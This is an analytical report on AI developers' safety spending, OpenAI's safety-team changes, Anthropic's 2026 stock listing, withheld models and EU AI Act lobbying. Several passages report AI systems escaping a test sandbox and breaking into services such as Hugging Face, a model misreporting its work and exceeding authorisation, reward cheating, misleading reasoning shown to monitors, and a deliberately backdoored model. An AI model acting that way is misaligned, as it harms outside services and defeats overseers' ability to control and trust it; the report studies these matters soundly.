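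Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep improving to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted tight feedback loops, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put more effort into testing the models it was developing and less into theoretical work on making much more powerful models safe. The parts of the reply that he quotes do not address compute.

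Part of the dispute was therefore about research strategy. A company with a model to release has a commercial reason to test that model rather than study one that doesn't exist yet. Christiano also gives a scientific reason for this preference, arguing that researchers learn most from systems that closely resemble dangerous ones.

Holmes made a case in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* for moving safety researchers into the main research arm, but granted that critics had good reason to doubt that OpenAI would prioritize safety work there. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence the training, but they lose a leader whose whole job is to argue for their budget.

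People kept leaving, and Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) in August that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained.

### How products compete for compute, staff and time

The same chips can serve customers, train the next model or run safety experiments. Serving customers brings in revenue now, and training the next model protects future sales. Safety experiments may produce no measurable revenue, so they are easy to postpone when chips are short.

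Other research at OpenAI has reportedly been short of computing power too. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that the company's researchers have to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who did not work on language models often got nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Even the teams behind its image and video products reportedly felt neglected. Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's models on independent tests.

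Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account. He said long-term, foundational research still took the majority of OpenAI's compute and investment. Foundational research includes a great deal of capabilities work, so his statement gives little indication of how much went to safety.

Frequent releases also leave safety staff less time to study longer-term problems, because the same people are needed to test new models. If a team needs four weeks to test each model, it has 44 weeks a year left for research with two releases, but only four with monthly releases. OpenAI has moved toward more frequent releases. In a July 2026 memo quoted in *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, Chen wrote that demands on safety kept increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles had shortened.

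Delay also costs money. OpenAI's annualized revenue of almost $50 billion is nearly $1 billion a week. If a new model would raise sales by 5 percent (an invented figure), each week of extra testing would cost about $50 million, and more if customers left for a rival. A safety researcher who asked for another month would have to show that it was worth about $200 million.

### OpenAI's safety teams in 2026

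OpenAI has reorganised its safety work several times since 2024:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the Superalignment team |
| Late 2024 | It dissolves the AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AGI |
| February 2026 | It dissolves the Mission Alignment team |
| July 2026 | It puts its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety, Mia Glaese |
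| End of July 2026 | It splits the work of the Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among senior staff (OpenAI denies disbanding the team) |

Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who left OpenAI when its AGI Readiness team ended, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company in 2026. She said it would be difficult to achieve OpenAI's mission without the kind of work the team did (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*.

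When OpenAI reorganised in July 2026, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports three other departures that summer: Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment; Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams; and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics.

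The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team. OpenAI replied that the team still existed and that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, points out that the two accounts describe the same arrangement, in which senior people in existing teams hold separate parts of the work, but differ on whether to call it a team.

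OpenAI held back some capabilities research for safety reasons in the same summer, so these changes alone don't show that its safety work was shrinking. In July, OpenAI models taking a test of their hacking skills escaped the test environment and broke into five services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause covered reinforcement learning on the newest models meant for release, and that the largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August.

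OpenAI also began to monitor its riskiest training and tests, which it estimated uses compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. If it monitored a quarter of all its compute (another invented figure), that would add 5 percent to the total, more than twice the 2 percent that its 2023 promise would have amounted to by 2025. OpenAI's total spending on safety may therefore have grown after it dissolved the Superalignment team. But the new spending is for safeguards on current models, while that team studied a problem that OpenAI said nobody had solved.

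### Counting safety papers

Comparing what each company spends on safety research would be the best way to check whether OpenAI is typical. Companies rarely publish those figures, so researchers count papers instead.

One team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. Based on its title and abstract, each paper was classed as AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. The model classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as safety. Safety's share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, and the number of safety papers from nine to 999, even though the 2026 figures leave out NeurIPS, which meets in December.

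The classifier uses only abstracts, and safety research is hard to separate from reliability research. A researcher who once studied how to fool image classifiers may now study how to fool chatbots, which adds a safety paper to the count without adding much new effort. The count also includes narrow papers that matter little for catastrophic risks, but it misses the workshop papers, preprints and blog posts where much safety research appears.

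The share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, when work begun after ChatGPT's release would have reached the conferences. Most of the new authors probably came from ordinary machine learning research, because the proportion of safety papers linked to a known safety organisation or funder fell from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of the 954 that the team could check in 2026 (16 percent). ChatGPT's success may therefore have increased safety research outside the AI companies by giving thousands of researchers a widely used system to study and a reason to study it.

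*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) found a similar trend in a larger set of conferences. Silva used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, and the safety share rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025. She stresses that the classifier's definition of safety largely determines the result. She counts misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk as safety, and discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of the ethics papers. Adding the ethics papers to the safety total would raise the share in every year and make its growth look less dramatic.

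Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, used a broader definition that includes reliability. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to classify 9,439 papers on generative AI by five large companies and six American universities up to March 2025, and counted 1,178 (12.5 percent) as safety and reliability research. This percentage isn't comparable with the one from the conference counts because it covers a narrower set of papers.

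### Counting what companies publish

For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index. Google's Gemini Flash 3 estimated from each title the probability that the item was about safety, and Finke counted the item as safety research if that probability rounded up to one. He then fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. OpenAI's share was rising, DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling.

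This doesn't establish that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic, because the samples are small and the margins of error overlap or nearly overlap. A classifier can infer little from a title alone, and a short blog post counts as much as a year's work. Commenters on Finke's essay pointed out that he had missed a separate website where Anthropic publishes much of its alignment research, and he agreed to add it in a later version. DeepMind also publishes a lot of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers its safety share.

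Another reader pointed out that frontier developers rarely publish research that improves their best models, a problem that more data would not fix. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 10 on safety and 90 on capabilities. If it publishes eight safety projects and 12 capabilities projects, safety makes up 40 percent of its publications. If competition then leads it to publish only four capabilities projects, safety's share rises to 67 percent, even though the research hasn't changed. Commercial success could have this effect because it makes capabilities findings more valuable to keep secret.

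### How safety can gain papers but not money

Across the whole field, safety's share of papers can differ from its share of spending for the same reason. In the invented example below, every published paper costs $200,000, and companies also do capabilities research that they never publish.

| | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 10 | 800 |
| Other papers | 2,990 | 9,200 |
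| Safety's share of papers | 0.3% | 8% |
| Spending on safety papers | $2 million | $160 million |
| Spending on other papers | $598 million | $1.84 billion |
| Unpublished capabilities research | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Safety's share of spending | 0.08% | 0.3% |

Safety's share of papers rises 24-fold, while its share of spending quadruples but remains below a third of a percent. The spending share depends almost entirely on how much of their unpublished research companies devote to safety. If they devoted 5 percent of the $50 billion to it, safety's share of all spending would rise to about 5 percent with no increase in papers.

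### Published spending figures

Several percentages look like measures of spending on safety, but most of them measure something else:

| Figure | What it measures | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (2023) | Compute that OpenAI promised to superintelligence alignment | OpenAI's announcement |
| 20% (2026) | Extra compute for monitoring, relative to the inference that OpenAI monitors | OpenAI's estimate |
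| 8.3% (2026) | Safety's share of accepted conference papers | A language model's reading of abstracts |
| 6% (2026) | Safety's share of Anthropic's research compute in one week | Anthropic's own classification |

Only Anthropic's figure measures what a company actually used for safety research. Anthropic used about $16 of compute on other research for every $1 on safety, but the figure covers only one week, and outsiders can't check how Anthropic sorted its projects. A ratio for the whole industry would need similar figures from OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies, and any ratio without them is a guess that deserves no weight.

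Anthropic's percentage also allows a rough estimate of how revenue has affected spending on safety research. The company spent at least $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, 6 percent of which is about $360 million. A year earlier, it spent $1.2 billion on the same category. Even if 20 percent of that had gone to safety, or $240 million, the amount would have risen by half while the share fell by more than two-thirds.

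### Safety research that improves products

Much safety research also makes products easier to sell, because it removes customers' doubts about them. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, names doubts about reliability and security as leading obstacles to the adoption of AI agents.

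The conference count gives a rough idea of the overlap. Four topics that plainly help products make up 53 percent of the safety papers (1,240 of 2,328): training models to behave as people want, making them robust against attacks, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safeguards. Scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, was central to the Superalignment team's plan and makes up 7 percent (164 papers). Less than 2 percent of the papers cover scheming and deception by AI systems or keeping control of a system that may be hostile, though more of that work may appear outside conferences.

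Research with commercial value can also improve safety. For example, the trick that gets a chatbot to insult a customer may also get it to explain how to make a weapon, and the same defence may stop both. But companies would fund much of this work for commercial reasons alone, so totals that include it overstate how much effort goes into problems that the market neglects.

Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that commercial pressure has also changed which safety methods companies favour. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings, while red-teaming and most other tests look only at what the model does. Such tests cannot prove that a model has no hidden goal, because a model that hides its goal during a test behaves the same as a model without one. Seth and Sankarapu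 argue that most of the largest developers have moved away from ambitious interpretability, with Anthropic as the main exception. They attribute this to pressure to release quickly, competition between countries, and behavioural tests being easier to run.

The evidence for a commercial motive is mixed. Seth and Sankarapu themselves cite studies showing that sparse autoencoders, a prominent interpretability technique, did worse than simpler methods on practical tasks, which is a good scientific reason to change research direction. Interpretability has also been the largest safety topic at the conferences since 2023, with 657 papers in all, so any retreat from it has been limited to certain companies.

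Simpler interpretability methods have meanwhile produced results that a company could use. In one study that Seth and Sankarapu describe, detectors that read a model's internal activity caught 95 to 99 percent of its deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones. Independent testers usually cannot run such detectors on the leading models, because companies don't give them access to the models' internals.

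OpenAI's safety news leans towards safeguards. Of the nine most recent items on its *Safety* news page in early November 2026, most dealt with misuse, rules for model behaviour, protection of teenagers or documentation for new models. One described how OpenAI detects misaligned models, and another introduced a tool for tracking and stopping AI workloads. The page is a poor guide to research budgets, but it shows which safety work OpenAI wants the public to see.

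### What companies learn from products in use

OpenAI has argued since ChatGPT's launch that releasing products teaches it about safety. Chen made the same argument in 2026, saying that combining research with real-world deployment speeds up feedback. The argument is clearly true of the harms Gans had in mind, which depend on how people behave.

Companies hold the records of how people use their products, so outsiders learn much less from that use. Companies also have financial reasons not to publish findings that could hurt sales or invite regulation. Strauss and colleagues found that only 4 percent of the company papers they studied dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or legal liabilities. Governments may therefore not learn about harms that companies discover, which weakens the case for adopting AI quickly in order to learn from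 its use.

The warning that led OpenAI to pause training in 2026 did not come from product use either. The models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. As developers use their strongest models in-house for longer before selling them, more dangerous surprises are likely to occur before release, when only a company's own safety researchers would find them.

The Singapore report concludes that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. A company could therefore double its safety research and still have the same accidents if it is too rushed to apply what its researchers already know.

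## Anthropic's stock market listing, November 2026

The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 disagreed with OpenAI's direction, including how it released and sold its models, according to Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026). On 19 November 2026, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) in history. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spent the autumn calling for AI development to slow down. The listing is therefore a partial test of whether a company can sell AI on this scale and still hold back when it thinks it should.

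### The share sale

Investors bought 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of $81.3 billion. About 956 million of the shares were new, so roughly $79.4 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders, according to Hindustan Times. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, 17 percent above the offer price. At the close, Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion counting shares it had promised to employees but not yet issued.

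Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately. Cybernews' *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* lists the buyers as AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All seven make chips or rent out computing power, so they earn more when AI developers buy more computing power.

The two sales brought Anthropic about $105 billion, equal to 12 percent of its nearly $900 billion in computing commitments. Customers, lenders and future investors will have to supply the rest, so the company needs its revenue to keep growing, whoever owns its shares. Amodei told CNBC that he hoped Anthropic would earn a credit rating good enough to borrow cheaply.

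The listing may also have political effects. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that funds tracking stock indexes will buy up to 30 percent of the offered shares by the end of the year. Many savers will then own a small stake in Anthropic without having chosen to, and a rule that hurts the company will cost them money. Olson's argument suggests that few would lobby over so small a loss, but politicians worry about falling markets. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October to warn that the IPO could bring risk into the financial system (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

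### Anthropic's case for selling at scale

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that refusing to build AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic set out to show that a company could build AI carefully and still make money, so that its competitors would have to compete on safety too, which he calls a "race to the top".

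Anthropic also argues that safety researchers need very capable models to study. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described an early example in 2023. Evan Hubinger's team was training a version of Claude with the hidden goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, to see whether RLHF would remove the deception. A weak model might fail to deceive anyone, in which case the experiment would show little about stronger ones. Very capable models cost billions of dollars to build, and sales and investors pay for them.

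Cash alone is a weaker argument for the listing, because Anthropic already held $132 billion in the first half of 2026, when its safety research used an estimated $360 million of compute. Private donations could matter more. The seven co-founders own about 10 percent of Anthropic, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, and have pledged to donate 80 percent of their holdings, or about $120 billion. If 1 percent of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the cost of a year of Anthropic's safety compute at the early 2026 rate. But the founders could choose other causes, and the value of their pledge depends on the share price.

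Success may also give Anthropic influence over its rivals and the law. In September, Amodei promised outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as its own employees, and Altman soon promised the same at OpenAI. Altman might have ignored Amodei's promise if it had come from a small laboratory that posed no competitive threat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of AI's risks depends on choices made by developers and governments. His proposals include mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a ban on training or releasing models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match.

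Having many customers can also make it easier to refuse one of them. Anthropic bars the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After it publicly defended those limits in February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic's Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026). Anthropic told investors that its position had cost it revenue, but its annualized revenue rose ninefold that year. A company that depended on military contracts would have found the same refusal much harder.

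### The critics' case

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a US research organisation, published the "MisAnthropic" statement. Its signatories, who included the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the physicist Max Tegmark, said that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. The statement had at least 80 signatories, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development, also signed, so not all the signatories were motivated by a wish to slow AI down.

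The prospectus contains some evidence for the charge. According to thezvi, Anthropic presents "closing the loop", in which its models help build their successors, as its core business plan, and expects to lose to competitors if the plan fails. Claude reportedly accounted for more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. METR, a non-profit that Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because of help from AI.

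The Center for AI Safety alleges that Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York while publicly supporting stronger oversight, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, argues that a company cannot convincingly call itself safe while it weakens its earlier commitments.

Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the initial training of models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September after four months there. He wrote that its staff understood the dangers well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible, according to Fortune (2026). On the day of the listing, he joined protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters and called for a ban on self-improving AI.

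Coxon left before any of his shares vested, so he had no financial reason to exaggerate the company's importance. But he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared that a race would force companies to cut corners later.

Anthropic answered that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. But Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment lead, said that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger added that he considered today's models low risk but worried about future systems that improve themselves.

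The two sides agree on much of the danger but disagree about whether one company helps by stopping alone. Stopping alone might make the outcome worse if the company's closest competitor is less careful, but this reasoning can justify giving up almost any promise that competitors have not made. If Anthropic's progress pushes its competitors to move faster, continuing development adds to the danger it was meant to reduce. The coordination Coxon calls for would avoid the choice between stopping alone and continuing, but no single company can bring it about.

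### Who can stop Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must balance shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The company is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and in a listed company they need about $2 million of stock to do so. Judges rarely overrule directors who have considered both interests. The status therefore protects directors who choose to slow AI development from investors who object, but it is unlikely to make a reluctant board slow down.

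The share structure is a stronger protection against investors, as International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* sets out:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other investors | One vote a share, but never more than 49.9 percent of the total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (a single share) | 50.1 percent on most matters |
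| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few special matters |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it |

Public shareholders therefore cannot vote to speed the company up or slow it down, but they can sell their shares, which would lower the value of employees' pay and make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

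The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Its directors could in principle replace the chief executive or block a release, which gives it more formal power than any other outside check. But thezvi points out that the founders can overrule it with the employees' support, and thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. One recent appointee is Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank.

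A dispute with the trustees could end like the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when a staff revolt restored Sam Altman. Anthropic's staff have a formal role through their Class E votes, which depend almost entirely on how many of their shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more weight to people who will not keep the money themselves. However, their chosen charities still gain from a higher share price, and the listing is set to make thousands of staff millionaires on paper. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) calls the outcome of such a dispute one of the murkier parts of the arrangement.

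The founders' control ends if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days in a row. A 450-day transition follows, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The trustees could then become much harder to overrule, but this could be many years away.

Anthropic's responsible scaling policy came closest to a promise to stop. The 2023 version committed the company not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required protections, even if competitors carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety", and argued that its policies had always given too little attention to the harm that current chatbots do. The policy still describes when Anthropic would slow down or strengthen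 its safeguards, but the company can remove those provisions too.

The change came nine months before the listing, so public shareholders did not cause it. Competition, which was already strong while the company was private, is a more plausible cause.

The prospectus does little to constrain Anthropic. About 94 of its pages cover risk factors, including the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but warning investors about a danger does not commit the company to avoiding it. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia Law School, told The Economist that approved disclosures limit a company's liability for securities fraud if a disaster happens. Anthropic also tells investors that it may fail to achieve its public purpose and that it does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, which leaves its managers free to spend on safety or growth.

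Two of the warnings are relevant to whether anyone could stop the company in time. Anthropic says its models may recognise when somebody is testing them, which limits how well it can judge their safety. A rule that blocks dangerous models works only if the tests find the danger. Anthropic also warns, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, that a catastrophe might cause so much damage that no insurer would cover it. Insurers often make risky businesses more careful by charging them more, and that check would be missing here.

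### OpenAI's withheld model

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the decision was based on results showing that Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

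The decision was more costly because OpenAI's annual developer conference opened the next day and Anthropic released a new model, Sonnet 5.5, on the day of the announcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Anthropic had also launched Opus 5.5 the week before, within weeks of Amodei's call for a slower pace. Anthropic, which had the stronger reputation for caution, kept releasing models that month while OpenAI held one back. The comparison is unfair to Anthropic if its models passed their tests, but OpenAI's decision shows that a commercially driven company can absorb a delay.

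OpenAI also had commercial reasons to wait. Customers do not want an assistant that misreports its work or exceeds its instructions. The company had released Astra's predecessor only weeks earlier, so it still had a strong product to sell. It also planned to keep training the same underlying model for later versions.

OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after one of its systems exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause bears more directly on capabilities research than the withheld release does, because a company can still use a withheld model to build the next one. On 18 November OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Anthropic y OpenAI temen que sus modelos más potentes sean* (2026).

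OpenAI's postponed listing is weaker evidence of restraint, because it is not clear that safety worries changed the decision, though they may have confirmed it. Altman said on 12 September that, with everything happening in safety, it was an "ill-advised moment to go public". But Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* points out that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, and it still planned to list that year. The remark also embarrassed Anthropic, a rival that was about to sell shares.

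### Doubts among staff

Five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Its reporters had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. Some of them thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop altogether. Some staff also feared that executives would put profits first.

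Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the two technical worries. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models are better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safeguards. Researchers also rely on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but the most advanced models reveal less of it and sometimes give misleading explanations that satisfy their monitors. If both trends continue, the companies will have the least reliable evidence about the models they are most worried about.

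Two dozen sources cannot show how common these doubts are, because Anthropic alone has about 5,300 employees and worried people have more reason to talk to reporters. The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is better evidence of wide concern, because 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed it, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support international tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but not for an immediate slowdown.

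Staff have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that a model is not safe just because nobody outside can use it, and that Anthropic could "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The point about safety is clearly right for accidents, because OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Internal use could also speed up capabilities research by freeing up chips and giving the developer a capable assistant for building the next model. Withholding a model from customers is therefore poor evidence that a company has slowed down.

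### The six-week delay

On 30 November, 11 days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining (the first and usually longest stage of training) for its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would use the time to strengthen security and alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called the delay substantial because US developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

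Anthropic delayed a training run on its own nine months after dropping its promise to pause alone. This went further than its critics or the prospectus had suggested it would. thezvi had read the filing to mean that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did.

The delay is small compared with the company's recent acceleration. If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as a year ago, it would make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it did before, even if all capabilities research stopped for the six weeks. Research would continue, because staff could keep running experiments and improving existing models.

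The delay may also cost less money than it seems to. Anthropic has been short of chips, and chips not used for pretraining can serve customers, so the delay could raise revenue for a few weeks, although releasing the next model later would hurt sales afterwards. Anthropic's shares slipped below the offer price in early trading on 24 November, the day of the Axios report, but rose 15.9 percent on the day of Amodei's announcement. Other news may have caused the rise, so it does not prove that investors reward caution.

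A decision is good evidence that a company has not given in to commercial pressure if the company gives up something it wants, a competitor gains, and no ordinary business reason explains the decision. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes closest to meeting these conditions, although it concerned how a customer would use the models rather than how fast Anthropic developed them. The withholding of the Astra model and the six-week delay are weaker evidence because both companies could recover most of what they gave up.

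Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety progress was not good enough by January. The company could make that commitment testable by stating in advance which results it needs and letting METR or another outside evaluator report whether it has them. If the evaluators found the work unfinished and Anthropic kept waiting even after a competitor released a better model, that would be strong evidence that commercial pressure had not determined its decision. Starting training with the work unfinished, or lowering the requirements first, would be strong evidence of the opposite. Starting on time after meeting the requirements would reveal much less, because safety and commercial considerations would both favor starting.

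## The EU AI Act and Europe's hoped-for AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic held back models voluntarily in the autumn of 2026 and could change their minds at any time. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies that train the most capable models to test them and reduce their dangers. The Act nearly lost those requirements in late 2023. ChatGPT's success had persuaded the European Parliament to write rules for the models behind chatbots, but it had also persuaded the French and German governments that Europe could produce a company like OpenAI if the rules did not get in the way. They had in mind Mistral, a Paris company with about 20 employees, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Neither sold anything on ChatGPT's scale, so their influence came largely from what governments hoped they would become.

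### Rules for models without a single purpose

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published its draft of the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The draft regulated AI by its use, banning a few uses, setting strict conditions for "high-risk" ones such as sorting job applications, and leaving most others alone. This approach worked poorly for models with many uses, such as writing poems, marking exams and screening job applicants. Lawmakers call these models general-purpose AI, and they had to decide whether the model's developer or a company that builds a hiring tool on it should be responsible for the result.

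An EU law needs approval from the elected Parliament and the Council, which represents member states' governments. The Council settled its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. Stibbe's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Generative AI* (2023) explains that this version exempted general-purpose AI from most of the Act and left the Commission to decide later which high-risk rules should apply to it.

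Parliament went further. Its members had debated general-purpose AI since the summer of 2022, according to *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels. Some rules would therefore probably have come without ChatGPT, but excitement over the chatbot made the debate more urgent. In March 2023 the two members leading the work, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating any system that writes complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a centre-right member, objected that this would cover many activities that carry no risk.

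Parliament then chose a middle course. Developers of "foundation models", which other companies can adapt to many tasks, would have to show regulators the foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of models that generate text or images would also have to summarise the copyrighted material used in training. Parliament adopted this position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to K&L Gates' *European Parliament Adopts Negotiating Mandate on European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023).

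American companies had lobbied hard before the vote. By mid-October 2023, members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI that year, 185 with companies or trade associations. The busiest month was March, when the high-risk proposal appeared. Sam Altman toured European capitals and said OpenAI would leave the EU if it could not comply, then withdrew the threat. The meeting records show who got access but not whether it affected the law, though Parliament did drop the proposal that the companies most disliked while keeping binding duties that they opposed.

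### November 2023

Parliament, the Council and the Commission were making progress in negotiating a system of tiers, with stricter rules for more powerful models, until France, Germany and Italy turned against it. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) described this as a U-turn "under pressure from their domestic AI companies" and said it could cause the whole Act to fail.

In a joint paper, the three governments proposed an alternative, "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to TechInformed. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI rather than in the technology. Each developer would publish a model card, a data sheet describing the model. Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI, France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules* adds that the card would include the results of bias studies and the model's intended uses, and that a European body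 would draw up guidelines. The three governments also wanted some leniency on sanctions. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the issue.

The argument for regulating applications instead of models is partly right, since the same model can be used to write a birthday card or to reject a job applicant. But a company that rents a model cannot repair a flaw inside it, and some dangers appear before there is any application, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed.

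Mistral started in the spring of 2023 and raised €105 million within weeks. Its lobbyist, Cédric O, had called for more regulation as France's secretary of state for digital affairs. At Mistral he wrote that the rules on foundation models would in effect prohibit European language models. Mistral's representatives met a senior Commission official just over two months after the company started, and dined with President Emmanuel Macron. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). Aleph Alpha argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications and not models, and the German government adopted the same position.

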